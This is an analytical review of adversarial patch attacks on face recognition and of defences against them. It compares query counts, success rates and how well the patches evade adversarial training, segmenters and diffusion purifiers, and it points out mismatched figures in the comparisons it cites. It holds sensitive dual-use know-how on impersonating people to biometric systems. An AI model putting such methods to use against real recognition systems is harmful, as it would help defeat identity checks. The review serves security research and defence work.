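SAP-DIFF, published in February 2025, has the lowest published query counts for impersonation by latent-space search. It creates a patch in the shape of a face mask by adjusting the latent code of Stable Diffusion. Wang and colleagues first convert photographs of the wearer and the target into latent codes and blend them. Each round of the search then removes a little noise from the blended code, decodes it into a picture, fits the picture to a three-dimensional model of the wearer's face and submits the result to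 the recognition model.

The search tries to reduce a loss with three weighted terms:

L = λ₁ L_adv + λ₂ L_attn + λ₃ L_dir

- L_adv is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the masked face and the target's photograph.
- L_attn concerns the attention weights inside the diffusion model, which link parts of the patch to parts of the wearer's face. Reducing it evens out those weights and so loosens the link.
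- L_dir is 1 minus the cosine between two directions. One is the direction in which the patch's code has moved since the start, and the other runs from the wearer's code to the target's.

Suppose each code has two numbers and the direction from wearer to target is (1, 0). L_dir is 0 for a patch whose code has moved by (2, 0) and 1 for one whose code has moved by (0, 2). The term pushes the patch towards the target's appearance.

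Wang and colleagues tested 500 pairs of different people from each of two photo collections. For each test, the table gives the impersonation rate and, in brackets, the average number of queries. The figures for RHDE and the joint search are the ones Wang and colleagues report for comparison.

| Photographs | Target model | SAP-DIFF | RHDE | Joint search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LFW | ArcFace | 98.00% (25) | 63.44% (507) | 49.50% (36) |
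| LFW | CosFace | 93.20% (47) | 48.06% (563) | 40.08% (77) |
| LFW | FaceNet | 95.00% (25) | 51.11% (636) | 72.83% (27) |
| CelebA-HQ | ArcFace | 96.40% (44) | 56.10% (515) | 44.48% (75) |
| CelebA-HQ | CosFace | 97.60% (54) | 42.90% (653) | 35.15% (99) |
| CelebA-HQ | FaceNet | 96.40% (11) | 48.18% (610) | 72.06% (27) |

According to its abstract, SAP-DIFF needs about 40% fewer queries than the best earlier method. Its six average query counts total 206, which is 39.6% less than the joint search's 341. The saving varies widely between tests. On FaceNet with LFW, SAP-DIFF needs 25 queries against 27 for the joint search, while on FaceNet with CelebA-HQ it needs 11 against 27. SAP-DIFF uses between a fiftieth and a twelfth as many queries as RHDE.

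The abstract also reports an average gain of 45.66 points in success rate. This figure compares SAP-DIFF's average of 96.1% with the average of five earlier methods, three of which are transfer attacks that made no queries. The average gain over the best earlier method in each test is about 32 points.

Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the loss and repeated the LFW tests:

| Version of SAP-DIFF | ArcFace | CosFace | FaceNet |
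|---|---|---|---|
| Full loss | 98.0% (25) | 93.2% (47) | 95.0% (25) |
| Without L_attn | 81.8% (57) | 78.4% (95) | 83.6% (70) |
| Without L_dir | 54.6% (187) | 62.6% (174) | 70.6% (132) |

Without the directional term L_dir, SAP-DIFF used several times as many queries as the joint search. Computing L_dir takes no queries, since it depends only on the two photographs and the diffusion model. Most of the reduction in queries therefore comes from steering the patch towards a picture of the target that the attacker already has.

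Wang and colleagues did not test how well simply pasting on the target's own mouth and chin would have worked. Xiao and colleagues' pasted eye strips, which involved no search, succeeded in up to 47.25% of pairs.

### Figures from different tests

Wang and colleagues say their comparison is fair because they followed the published settings of each earlier method. However, many of the figures they give for those methods are identical to those in the original papers, where they were measured on other tasks.

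The three LFW results for the joint search match the identification results on the database of 5,752 people to two decimal places. The RHDE results for CosFace and FaceNet match those that Wei, Guo and Yu obtained with one particular sticker on a classification task. GenAP's results for ArcFace and CosFace on CelebA-HQ match the transfer rates that Xiao and colleagues measured with eyeglass-shaped patches on 400 pairs.

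The success rates of 40.08% and 48.06% also cannot be results on the 500 pairs, because any success rate on 500 pairs must be a multiple of 0.2%, as all of SAP-DIFF's rates are.

The tasks differed meaningfully in difficulty. SAP-DIFF had to pass a similarity threshold against one photograph, with a mask over much of the lower face. The joint search had to make the target the best match in a whole database, with a small patch that could not cover the eyes, nose or mouth. This second task, identification, can be much harder, as GenAP's lower transfer rate against a gallery of 400 people showed. RHDE's task was easier in one respect, because the target was always the model's second-best match for the wearer's face.

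The comparison also works against SAP-DIFF because both papers average queries over successful attacks only, which favors a method that often fails. The joint search could use up to 250 queries on a face. On CosFace with LFW, about 40 of every 100 attempts succeeded, using 77 queries on average, and the other 60 would have used all 250. That makes 40 × 77 + 60 × 250 = 18,080 queries, or about 450 per success. With the same limit, SAP-DIFF would need about 66 per success. If the two methods had faced the same task, SAP-DIFF's real advantage would have been much larger than 40%.

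### Access to embeddings and the missing gradient

SAP-DIFF needs the target to return embeddings. The joint search and RHDE need only names and scores, and DevoPatch needs only a decision. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not work directly on commercial services that return only confidence scores. They suggest reinforcement learning, which the joint search already uses, as future work.

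Even with embeddings, there is a gap in the published algorithm. Each round adjusts the patch's code using the gradient of the whole loss, which includes L_adv. To compute how L_adv responds to the code, the attacker needs to know three things:

1. how the code changes the picture of the masked face
2. how that picture changes the embedding
3. how the embedding changes the similarity.

Gradient-based search in latent space requires knowing how the picture changes with the latent code, how the embedding changes with the picture, and how the attack loss changes with the embedding. An attacker can compute the first from the diffusion model's decoder and the face-fitting step, and the third from the embedding itself. The second depends on the target model's internal parameters, which a black-box attacker does not have. A returned embedding gives the model's output for one picture but not how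 that output would change if the picture were slightly different.

Wang and colleagues don't explain how they filled this gap. Measuring the slopes by trial would take far more queries than they report. For a 512 × 512 pixel picture, Stable Diffusion's latent code has 4 × 64 × 64 = 16,384 numbers, so one full measurement would need 32,768 queries, two for each number. SAP-DIFF averaged between 11 and 54 queries for the entire search.

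The experiments may have taken the gradient from the target model itself. SAP-DIFF would then be a white-box attack, and its queries would really be optimisation steps. Success rates of 93% to 98% would be unremarkable, since pixel-space search with full access did as well in Xiao and colleagues' tests.

The experiment without the directional term suggests the opposite. A search with exact gradients should still have fooled ArcFace most of the time, unless it stopped early, but the search succeeded in only 54.6% of pairs. Perhaps it used the target's answers for little more than deciding when to stop. The query counts will be hard to interpret until someone reproduces the method against a truly black-box target.

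It is also unknown whether the diffusion model made the patches look more natural as well as keeping the query count low. Wang and colleagues describe the patches as realistic and imperceptible, but they report no FID, LPIPS or human ratings.

### Computation for each patch

A search that makes few queries can still be slow. Wei, Guo and Yu timed RHDE, which makes hundreds of queries to the target, at about 70 seconds per photograph. On the same faces, the pixel-space hat sticker of Komkov and Petiushko took 325 seconds and the pixel-space eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues took 536, although both ran on a surrogate and made no queries to the target. RHDE was also the most successful, dodging FaceNet on 76.26% of faces, compared with 28.85% for the hat sticker and 21.21% for the frames.

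RHDE's queries were quick because the researchers ran their own copy of the model. DevoPatch, also running its model locally, made 10,000 queries to an image classifier for each of 1,000 pictures in 6.33 hours on one graphics processor, or about 23 seconds per picture. Against a commercial service that accepts 10 requests a second, 10,000 queries would take nearly 17 minutes.

SAP-DIFF probably uses more computation per query than any of the other methods, because every round runs part of a large diffusion model and a three-dimensional reconstruction of the face. Wang and colleagues report no running times, so the amount of extra computation per query saved is unknown.

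### Paying once for many patches

Attackers can also do most of the computation in advance. GenAP and SAP-DIFF use generators that others have trained and released, so their users only need to run the search. Adv-Inpainting and the generator of Claudel and colleagues need their own training run, after which each patch takes one pass through the network. If training took a day and the alternative was a 536-second search for each patch, training would save time after about 160 patches. Claudel and colleagues acknowledge that generating patches in one pass reduces performance, and their impersonation rate is 26.7%.

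Another way to spread the search computation is to reuse one patch on many people. Wang and colleagues took patches that SAP-DIFF had made for particular targets and put them on 500 other faces from LFW. The new wearers passed as the target in 73% of cases on ArcFace, 85.6% on CosFace and 99.2% on FaceNet. The FaceNet rate is higher than the 95% for the pairs that SAP-DIFF had optimised. Either the selected patches were unusually good, or the mask shows so much of the target's face that the wearer's own face hardly affects FaceNet's result.

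Kaznacheev and colleagues designed their forehead patch, GaP, from the start to work for any wearer. Its search uses no gradients and no generative model. Each round tries a batch of random blobs and keeps the best one. A few numbers describe a blob's strength, position, size and angle, so each round searches over few values.

The abstract reports about 10,000 queries, while the description of the method gives roughly 20,000, at 32 queries a round. Testing one blob takes four similarity scores, because the search patches two photographs of one person and compares each with both originals. If the 32 queries are 32 blobs, the search needs four times as many scores as either count. It reaches much of its final success rate within the first few thousand queries.

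On LFW, GaP achieved dodging on SphereFace in 98.9% of cases, more often than on ArcFace or FaceNet. On CelebA, these were the dodging rates for GaP and the two unoptimised controls:

| Patch | ArcFace | FaceNet |
|---|---|---|
| GaP | 69.0% | 86.9% |
| A stranger's forehead | 6.0% | 64.3% |
| Plain grey rectangle | 2.4% | 23.8% |

As on LFW, the search accounts for nearly all of the effect on ArcFace but much less of it on FaceNet, where the queries added about 23 points.

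GaP takes 20,000 queries, against an average of about 34 per pair over SAP-DIFF's six tests, but the attacker runs GaP's search only once. GaP would therefore need fewer queries per person after about 580 wearers, or 290 if the lower count for GaP is right. The comparison favors GaP, because GaP only has to achieve dodging, while SAP-DIFF has to make the model match the wearer to one particular person. GaP's queries are also easier to make, because they can go to an open copy of ArcFace.

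The low cost comes with a patch that, as Kaznacheev and colleagues concede, human observers would probably notice in many real security settings.

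## Do adversarially trained models resist either kind of patch?

Nearly all the success rates so far were measured on models trained only on ordinary photographs. The most common way to harden a model is adversarial training, which attacks the model during training and teaches it to answer correctly anyway.

### What the model learns to withstand

Each round of adversarial training has two steps. The computer first looks for the change to each training picture that makes the model err as badly as possible. It then adjusts the model's parameters to reduce the error on the changed pictures. In symbols, training solves

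min over θ of the average of [ max over δ in S of L(f(x + δ; θ), y) ]

θ denotes the model's parameters, x a photograph, y its correct label, L the size of the error and S the set of changes the attack may make. The usual method for the inner step is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeatedly shifts every pixel in the direction that increases the error and brings the total change back into S. Models trained this way are called PGD-AT.

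Adversarial training trains a model only on image changes from a chosen set, S. This set usually contains every change that shifts each pixel by at most a small amount, such as 8 of 255 brightness levels. Adversarial eyeglass frames change fewer than 10% of the pixels, but they lie far outside S because they can change those pixels by the full range.

A toy example shows why a model that resists faint noise may not resist patches, and vice versa. Suppose a model scores ten regions of Anna's face and accepts her if the scores add up to more than zero. Faint noise can lower every score by 0.1. A patch can replace one score with −0.5 but cannot affect the other nine.

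| Model | No attack | Faint noise everywhere | Patch on one region |
|---|---|---|---|
| One strong clue of 1.0, from the eyes | 1.0 | 0.9 | −0.5 |
| Ten weak clues of 0.08 each | 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.22 |

Training on noise favours a model that relies on a few strong clues, because noise can disrupt many weak clues at once, whereas training on patches favours a model in which no single region decides the total. A model with strong clues from several regions would resist both attacks, so the two goals need not conflict.

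### Noise-trained models against eyeglass frames

Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, tested whether hardening a model against noise also protects it against the eyeglass frames of Sharif and colleagues. They used a network that identifies ten celebrities and gets 98.94% of ordinary test photographs right. The frames were digital and designed for dodging. The attack was adaptive, since the search had full access to each hardened model.

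The most robust of the noise-trained models, which was trained on noise of up to 8 levels, still fell below 40% accuracy once the frames were strong enough. It also became much less accurate on unaltered photographs. Wu and colleagues put this loss at about 20%, but they also report accuracy below 70% on those photographs, which makes the loss at least 29 points.

Two variations did no better. Starting training with weak noise and strengthening it in stages preserved more accuracy on unaltered pictures but gave much less protection against the frames. Randomised smoothing, which adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer, left accuracy below 20% even against fairly weak frames.

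Adversarial training made these models more robust to noise, so a failure to learn any robustness does not explain their weakness against patches. Wu and colleagues tested them with noise of 8 levels, which reduced the ordinary model's accuracy to 0%. A model trained in stages up to 16 levels kept 73.62% accuracy.

### Training on occlusions

Wu and colleagues then changed S in their defence against occlusion attacks (DOA), where the training attack places a rectangle on the face image. The attack slides a plain grey rectangle around the image to find where it causes the largest error, then runs a pixel-space search inside the rectangle at that position. The rectangle covers about 10% of the image. A faster version uses the model's gradients to shortlist positions.

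They compared the models on a square patch that pushes every face towards one chosen identity. These are the accuracies for the ordinary model, the model trained on noise in stages up to 16 levels, and the model trained on rectangles of 100 by 50 pixels:

| Share of picture covered | Ordinary training | Noise training | Occlusion training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.30% | 94.15% | 99.30% |
| 5% | 80.69% | 48.26% | 98.72% |
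| 10% | 41.21% | 34.38% | 97.83% |
| 15% | 19.41% | 28.85% | 97.18% |
| 20% | 9.76% | 23.54% | 81.24% |
| 25% | 5.75% | 19.02% | 24.19% |

Against small patches, the noise-trained model did worse than the undefended model. Occlusion training did not reduce accuracy on ordinary images, and it gave nearly complete protection against patches covering up to 15% of the picture, which is more than the training rectangles covered. Against patches covering 25%, most of that protection was gone.

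Training on rectangles also made the model more resistant to other shapes. Occlusion-trained models resisted the eyeglass frames far better than noise-trained ones, and they resisted a heart, a large triangle, and a mixture of triangles and a circle.

Training on the same rectangles did not help against noise. With noise of 4 levels, the model trained on rectangles was right 1.06% of the time and the ordinary model 1.70%. This is the reverse of the mismatch in the toy example.

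Li and Ji (2021), in *Generative Dynamic Patch Attack*, repeated the eyeglass test on the same ten celebrities and added a defence of their own, which trains on patches from a generator. These are the accuracies before the attack and after 300 steps of it:

| Training | No attack | Eyeglass frames |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 98.9% | 0.0% |
| Whole-image noise | 97.3% | 36.6% |
| Occlusions, faster search | 99.2% | 81.9% |
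| Occlusions, full search | 99.0% | 85.9% |
| Generator's patches | 99.6% | 94.9% |

Their noise-trained model lost less than two points of ordinary accuracy, so the large loss that Wu and colleagues saw depends on how the model is trained. The weakness against frames was the same in both studies.

### Masks that defeat occlusion training

All these results come from one network and ten people. *FACESEC* tested occlusion training on five networks and 100 people, and the protection was much less general.

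The framework describes an attacker by four properties: the kind of change, what the attacker knows about the target, whether the aim is dodging or impersonation, and whether each face gets its own pattern or many faces share one. The kinds of change include whole-image noise, eyeglass frames, stickers on the cheeks and forehead, and a face mask. The mask's pattern is a 16 by 8 grid of colours stretched over the lower face. The attack therefore sets only 384 colour values, but it searches them directly, without a generative model.

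Before hardening, all three wearable attacks dodged recognition in at least 94% of cases when the attacker had full knowledge of the model. After all five networks were retrained with DOA, masks still succeeded more than 70% of the time on four of them.

The exception was FaceNet, where retraining cut the mask's success from 100% to 24%, but the network remained considerably more vulnerable to frames and stickers. By contrast, VGGFace, the type of network Wu and colleagues had used, kept more than 70% accuracy against frames and stickers but was very vulnerable to masks.

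Patch size cannot be the whole reason, although DOA had failed against very large squares. VGGFace resisted the stickers, which cover about 20% of the picture, twice the area of Wu and colleagues' training rectangles. Position may matter more, since a mask hides the nose and mouth while the stickers avoid the most informative parts of the face. *FACESEC* did not separate the effect of position from that of the pattern's coarseness.

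The framework's other finding, that ArcFace tends to be more robust, comes from models without DOA and mainly from patterns that several faces share. When 20 faces shared one pair of frames, dodging succeeded in 2% of cases on the largest ArcFace network, 23% on VGGFace and 62% on FaceNet. When each face had its own frames, the rate on that ArcFace network was 98%. Shared masks succeeded 67% of the time on it, compared with 56% on VGGFace. Reusable patterns other than masks are thus harder to find for ArcFace, but it gives hardly any protection against a white-box attacker who makes a separate pattern for each face.

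### Training on one kind of patch and testing on the other

*FACESEC* shows that a model trained to resist one patch can fail against another, but its training and test patches both came from searches over colours. It therefore doesn't test whether the way a patch is made matters to a hardened model. Li and Ji's experiments come closest to answering that question.

Their attack trains a network that takes a photograph and outputs both a pattern and a position for it. For the defence, they train this generator and the recognition model against each other, so the generator learns to find the weakest region and the recognition model learns from each patch. The trained generator takes 2.76 seconds for 470 photographs, compared with 129 to 249 seconds for the two versions of DOA's search.

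They then tested models trained on noise, on DOA's pixel-space occlusions and on the generator's patches against all three attacks. These are the accuracies on faces:

| Trained on | Whole-image noise | Pixel-space patch | Generator's patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-image noise | 96.1% | 32.8% | 30.5% |
| Pixel-space occlusions | 0% | 88.1% | 86.9% |
| Generator's patches | 94.6% | 90.4% | 88.2% |

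Training on either kind of patch protected against the other. The model trained on pixel-space occlusions lost only 1.2 percentage points when tested on patches from the generator instead, or about six of the 470 test photographs. The noise-trained model failed about equally against both kinds. For these models, how a patch was made mattered far less than whether the attack was a patch or noise.

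The generator-trained model's high score against noise is unexpected for a model trained on patches. The occlusion-trained model's 0% score is closer to what we would expect from the toy example.

The result is weaker evidence about latent-space search than the table might suggest. Li and Ji's generator is trained only to fool the recognition model, with no discriminator and no natural images. Its patches on faces do resemble eyes, noses and mouths, but nothing in the training keeps them realistic. GenAP's patches come from a generator already trained to draw faces, and they might exploit different weaknesses. A model trained on thousands of speckled rectangles may have learned to discount speckle, which would not help against a plausible pair of eyes.

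### Adv-Inpainting against noise-trained face models

The main evidence on realistic patches comes from Adv-Inpainting, the method that fills a hole in the wearer's photograph with content matched to the face. Li and colleagues trained it on ArcFace and FaceNet together and tested it on two hardened models, one trained with PGD-AT and the other with TRADES, a form of adversarial training that balances accuracy on clean pictures against consistent predictions on attacked ones.

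Li and colleagues' method succeeded at impersonation in 52.3% of cases on PGD-AT and 35.5% on TRADES. They plot the results but state figures only for their own method, so they give no numerical margin over GenAP or pixel-space search in the text.

Li and colleagues do not describe how the two models were trained. The public collection *RobFR* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2020) includes models with the same names, which were trained on whole-image noise of up to 8 levels, with no patches. If Li and colleagues used these or similar models, their test has the same mismatch as Wu and colleagues' experiments.

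The *RobFR* models do resist noise. An iterative attack needed changes of about 10.3 levels to make the PGD-AT model fail to match two photographs of one person, compared with at most 1.8 levels for any of 15 ordinary models. Even limiting the total change instead of the change in each pixel weakened this advantage. The PGD-AT model then withstood 2.6 times as much noise as the best ordinary model, down from 5.8 times.

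Adv-Inpainting seems to fool hardened models about as often as ordinary ones, although using two surrogates against the hardened models probably helped. With ArcFace alone as the surrogate, it fooled three unseen ordinary models in 37% to 42% of cases on CelebA.

Some of the 52.3% may also be unrelated to the patch. The PGD-AT model in *RobFR* classifies 91.3% of unattacked pairs correctly, compared with 98.2% to 99.7% for models without adversarial training. If its errors are evenly split between false matches and false non-matches, it accepts about 9% of strangers without any attack. Li and colleagues don't report a rate for the same pairs without a patch, so the effect on their figure is unknown.

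### Do these defences fail because they expect gradient-made noise?

Li and colleagues explain their result by arguing that most robust models train on gradient-based examples and so cannot defend against an attack that manipulates deep features. *Adv-Attribute* (2022), a method that edits facial attributes across the whole picture, also cites gradient-based training to explain its reported success against PGD-AT and TRADES models. Neither paper supports its explanation with an experiment that isolates the cause.

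The explanation is right that the defences were trained on a different attack. But the size and concentration of the change distinguish the attacks these models resist from those they don't better than the use of gradients does. The eyeglass frames in Wu and colleagues' tests were also made with gradients, and they defeated noise-trained models without deep features. Adv-Inpainting uses gradients too, since its networks learn by following the surrogate's response.

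Changing a face's features instead of adding noise is also not enough to defeat adversarially trained models. *Non-Adaptive Adversarial Face Generation* (2025) attacks with whole generated faces, and its success rate against such models from the *RobFR* collection was below 4%. The paper suggests that these models' similarity scores are distributed very differently from those of the attacker's own model. The attack may therefore have failed because it transferred badly, not because the hardened models handled generated faces well.

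Noise-trained models are not reliably safe from gradient-made noise either. In *Improving the Transferability of Adversarial Attacks on Face Recognition* (2025), Zhou, Yin and colleagues optimised noise of up to 10 levels on MobileFace and tested it on four adversarially trained face models. Eight earlier attacks succeeded between 2.5% and 38.6% of the time. Their method, which varies the surrogate by retraining it from several starting points, succeeded between 42.6% and 71.6% of the time. These rates are as high as Adv-Inpainting's, although the models, thresholds and photographs differ. Older noise attacks' low success rates may therefore reflect poor transfer as much as a strong defence.

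A direct test of the explanation would use a pixel-space patch and a realistic one against the same hardened models, with the same face region and surrogate models. If both patches succeeded equally often, the concentration of the change in one region would be enough to explain why the hardened models fail. If the realistic patch succeeded much more often, that would support Li and colleagues.

### A recent competition

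In *Adversarial Attack Challenge for Secure Face Recognition 2025*, Tremoço, Medvedev and colleagues (2025) report a competition in which teams built face recognition systems to withstand attacks generated on a separate ArcFace model. The only entry that used PGD adversarial training came last of four, and attacks on it succeeded 52.5% of the time. Attacks succeeded 30.84% of the time against the winner, a FaceNet model that blurred each image before processing it.

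This is weak evidence against adversarial training itself, because the losing entry recognised faces poorly even without an attack. Its error rate on clean photographs was 39%, against 4% for the winner. Tremoço and colleagues also caution that the success of adversarial training depends on how it is implemented and how well it matches the attacks.

The attacks included a grid of black lines drawn over the face, which none of the teams had seen in the training data. The grid requires no optimisation, but it prevented a correct match in 54% to 73% of attempts, depending on the entry. All four entries did worse against it than against optimised noise confined to small areas of the image. Neither attack is a patch that a person could wear, and the competition tested no patches from a generative model.

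## Do patch detection, removal and certified defences depend on how a patch was made?

The winner of the 2025 competition blurred each photograph before recognising it, which changes the picture and leaves the model alone. More elaborate defences of this sort fall into three families:

- A patch segmenter is a network that marks the pixels it takes for a patch, so that the system can blank them out before recognition.
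- A purifier passes the picture through a generative model, which repaints it as a more ordinary picture.
- A certified defence comes with a proof that, for a given picture, no patch up to a stated size can change the output.

A segmenter has to recognise the patch, so it may miss kinds of patch that were not in its training data. A purifier works only if the patch is abnormal under its generative model. A certified defence's guarantee does not depend on the patch's appearance.

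### Marking the patch and blanking it out

*RADAP* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) trains a segmenter to find patches on faces and a recognition model to cope with the holes the segmenter leaves. Both are trained with random, irregularly shaped blobs. For the recognition model, the blobs hide parts of each face. For the segmenter, the researchers fill the blobs with dodging patterns from a pixel-space search against MobileFaceNet, a compact network. The segmenter learns to mark the filled blobs, and errors near their edges are penalised more heavily.

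A last step guards against attackers who know the segmenter. It divides the picture into 64 cells of 14 by 14 pixels and blanks a whole cell if the segmenter has marked more than 14 of its 196 pixels. The whole cell can still be blanked even if the segmenter misses most of the patch.

The main test used a closed set, meaning that the model picks one name from a fixed list, here of 100 people. These are the shares of photographs it named correctly while pixel-space patches tried to make it fail. Segment and Complete (SAC) is an earlier segmenter, and PatchCleanser is a certified defence:

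| Defence | No patch | Glasses | Stickers | Respirator | Irregular blobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PatchCleanser | 92.70% | 5.18% | 63.21% | 0.44% | 12.10% |
| SAC | 92.97% | 30.76% | 90.66% | 79.24% | 21.83% |
| RADAP without the grid | 94.00% | 91.39% | 92.55% | 87.46% | 78.86% |
| RADAP with the grid | 94.01% | 84.72% | 91.28% | 83.55% | 69.79% |

RADAP's segmenter was not trained on glasses, stickers or respirators. It still located the glasses almost perfectly, as its result was close to the 91.42% that blanking their exact outline would have given. With the same exact outline blanked, a recognition model that had not been trained on faces with blob-shaped holes reached only 64.23%, so that training made a large difference.

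The results also held for three recognition networks not used to train the segmenter. Without the grid, accuracy against glasses stayed between 91.25% and 93.87%. Against three stronger attacks (an automatically tuned pixel-space search, TAP and RSTAM), it stayed between 89.96% and 91.66%.

None of these attacks appears to use a generative model. RSTAM randomly rotates, scales and shifts the picture during the search. TAP is less clear, because Liu, Shen and colleagues cite the GenAP paper for it and once describe it as generating patches with varied attributes and styles. In their experiments they class it as a method that diversifies its inputs, which fits the GenAP paper's pixel-space baselines and not GenAP itself. All the attacks could change each colour by at most 30% of the brightness range, so traces of the wearer's own face remained in every patch. RADAP's figures are good evidence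 about new shapes and models, but they don't cover generated patches.

Real systems usually have to compare people who were absent from training, a task called open-set recognition. Liu, Shen and colleagues tested the segmenter on this task without retraining it, using pairs from LFW and a threshold that accepts one stranger in a thousand. The five recognition networks accepted 98% or more of genuine pairs without a patch, 79.63% to 98.83% with a glasses patch, and 66.30% to 95.56% with a respirator patch. The top of the glasses range is weak evidence for RADAP, because the same network still accepted 91% of genuine pairs with JPEG compression alone.

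RADAP was then tested against an adaptive attack, which replaces the segmenter's yes-or-no marking with a smooth approximation that gradients can pass through. Without the grid, accuracy fell from 91.39% to 16.45% against glasses and from 87.46% to 4.61% against a respirator. With the grid, it was 82.85% and 81.81%, respectively. RADAP's resistance to an informed attacker thus comes almost entirely from the grid. The adaptive test covered only pixel-space dodging on one closed-set network.

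### Do natural-looking patches slip past?

*Embodied Active Defense* (2024) contains the most direct test on faces of whether a detector trained on noisy patches will miss a natural-looking one, as researchers often suppose. It ran four attacks on an ArcFace network, using 100 pairs of identities, full access to the recognition model and a patch covering 8% of the image. Two of the attacks, MIM and EoT, search pixel space. MIM carries momentum from one step to the next, and EoT averages over random transformations. The other two are GenAP and Face3DAdv.

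The defences included SAC and PatchZero, which used the same segmenter but treat its output differently. One version of the segmenter trained on patches of random noise and another on EoT's patches. Local gradient smoothing needs no training and simply dampens areas where brightness changes sharply. These are the impersonation rates:

| Defence | MIM (pixel) | EoT (pixel) | GenAP (latent) | Face3DAdv (latent) |
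|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% | 99% | 89% |
| Gradient smoothing | 5.1% | 7.2% | 33.7% | 30.6% |
| SAC, trained on noise | 6.1% | 9.1% | 67.7% | 64.6% |
| PatchZero, trained on noise | 4.1% | 5.2% | 59.4% | 45.8% |
| SAC, trained on EoT patches | 3.2% | 3.2% | 18.9% | 22.1% |
| PatchZero, trained on EoT patches | 3.1% | 3.2% | 19.1% | 27.4% |

As expected, the noise-trained segmenter stopped nearly all pixel-space impersonations but fewer than half of GenAP's latent-space ones. Against PatchZero, 7% to 8% of dodging attempts with pixel-space patches succeeded, compared with 57% to 58% with latent-space patches. SAC let through over 70% of dodging attempts of either kind. It uses the same segmenter as PatchZero, so its failures probably come from how it fills in the marked shape, which may hide too much of the face.

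Training the segmenter on EoT patches cut GenAP's success by about two thirds, although its training data still included no generated patches. So part of the weakness came from using random noise as a stand-in for real attacks. GenAP still succeeded about six times as often as the pixel-space attacks.

The experiment probably exaggerates the gap, because the patches and faces came from the same generator and may have shared its texture. The researchers rebuilt the test faces with EG3D, a GAN that produces three-dimensional faces, and optimised the latent-space patches in EG3D's latent space. Generated skin might stand out more on a camera photograph, but no experiment here repeats the comparison on ordinary photographs.

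Knowing the defence helped an attacker at least as much as using a generator. An adaptive attack raised the impersonation success rate against the noise-trained PatchZero to 89.8%. The later *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* tried a wider range of adaptive attacks and reported the worst result for each defence. In those tests, PatchZero trained on EoT patches, which had looked much safer than the noise-trained version, let through 98.99% of impersonations and 98% of dodging attempts. SAC was an exception. GenAP had no knowledge of the defence but succeeded more often against the noise-trained SAC (67.7%) than the adaptive attack did (48%).

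The defence that both papers propose turns the camera and combines several views of the face instead of looking for patches, so it depends less on the patch's texture. Against it, impersonation succeeded in 5.1% of cases with GenAP and 4.1% with MIM. Against the improved version, the most successful adaptive attack reached 7.37% for impersonation and 14.43% for dodging, though only on simulated faces.

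### What person detectors show about escaping and attacking

Research on finding people in street scenes helps to explain why natural-looking patches escape. Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, compared 11 defences against 13 attacks that try to hide a person from a detector. The measure is average precision, which here is higher when the detector finds more people correctly. These are the results for SAC, with the overlap between the area it marked and the true patch:

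| Attack | How it makes the patch | No defence | After SAC | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdvPatch | pixel-space search | 33.89% | 52.37% | 20.92% |
| T-SEA | pixel-space search | 36.57% | 48.79% | 21.22% |
| GNAP | generative model | 73.48% | 73.47% | 0.07% |
| DM-NAP | diffusion model | 71.23% | 71.42% | 1.32% |

SAC almost completely missed the generated patches, but those patches did little harm. The detector found more people with generated patches and no defence than with pixel-space patches after SAC had cleaned the image. A low detection rate therefore does not make a patch dangerous. On faces, however, the generated patches both evaded detection and worked, with GenAP fooling the undefended model 99% of the time.

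Zheng and colleagues conclude that a segmenter fails on natural patches because they differ from its training examples. By FID, which compares sets of images, the noisy patches resembled one another, while the natural ones were further away. The usual explanation is that noisy patches contain more high-frequency detail, but Zheng and colleagues found little difference in such detail between the two kinds. *Diffusion to Confusion* (2023), which introduced DM-NAP, had already suggested that SAC's training on noise might be the cause.

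Retraining supports this account. After Zheng and colleagues retrained three defences on a large, varied set of patches, average precision under DM-NAP rose from 68.50% to 76.48% for SAC and from 71.37% to 85.71% for NAPGuard, a patch detector. The set included DM-NAP's own patches, so these gains do not show that a detector can learn to catch natural patches in general. On AdvCloak, an attack left out of the training data, SAC improved from 4.17% to 71.29%, but another detector, Adyolo, rose only from 18.29% to 22.36%.

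Kumar and Agarwal (2026), in *The Unseen Adversaries*, found a similar dependence on familiarity in detectors that only decide whether a picture contains a patch. Detectors using features from VGG16, an older image network, did best on patches they had trained on, while those using a vision transformer did best on patches they had not seen in training. Neither study tested faces.

### Repainting the picture

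DiffPure, which *Adversarial Diffusion Across Modalities* (2026) calls the canonical diffusion-based defence for images, adds noise to the picture and uses a diffusion model to remove it. The model tends to restore what natural pictures contain, so it removes faint adversarial noise along with the added noise. A patch is harder to remove because its pattern is strong, and enough noise to destroy it also erases the features that identify the wearer.

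*DIFFender* (2023) repaints only the patch. It runs a single noise-removal step, marks the places where the results differ most, and has Stable Diffusion fill the marked region, guided by the rest of the picture. The researchers use eight attacked images to tune the text prompts that steer the model. In the extended version, *Real-world Adversarial Defense against Patch Attacks based on Diffusion Model* (2024), accuracy on ImageNet photographs was 88.3% when a pixel-space patch covered 5% of the picture, the size used for tuning, and 56.6% when it covered 15%.

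DIFFender was tested against two attacks on LFW faces, with FaceNet as the recognition model. Accuracy was 81.1% against Li and Ji's trained generator, which has no constraint to keep its patches realistic, and 60.7% against RHDE, which places an ordinary sticker where it does the most harm. RHDE was also the hardest attack for DIFFender on ImageNet, where accuracy was 53.5% with one network and 70.3% with another. A real sticker has a normal texture, which may make it harder to locate. These results are consistent with natural-looking patches being harder to defend against, but they are not evidence about latent-space search, because RHDE uses no generative model.

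DIFFender's face tests did not include GenAP or any adaptive attack. *Reinforced Embodied Active Defense* tested DIFFender against an adaptive attack, but only in the recognition of three-dimensional objects. The adaptive attack succeeded in 45.08% of cases, less often than two attacks that ignored the defence (54.71% and 61.40%). An attacker who knows the defence can always use the ordinary attack instead, so 45% must understate the weakness. Zheng and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the diffusion model's randomness, which makes adaptive attacks hard to optimise, so a failed adaptive attack is weak evidence that the defence is sound.

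### Comparing a patched face with its original

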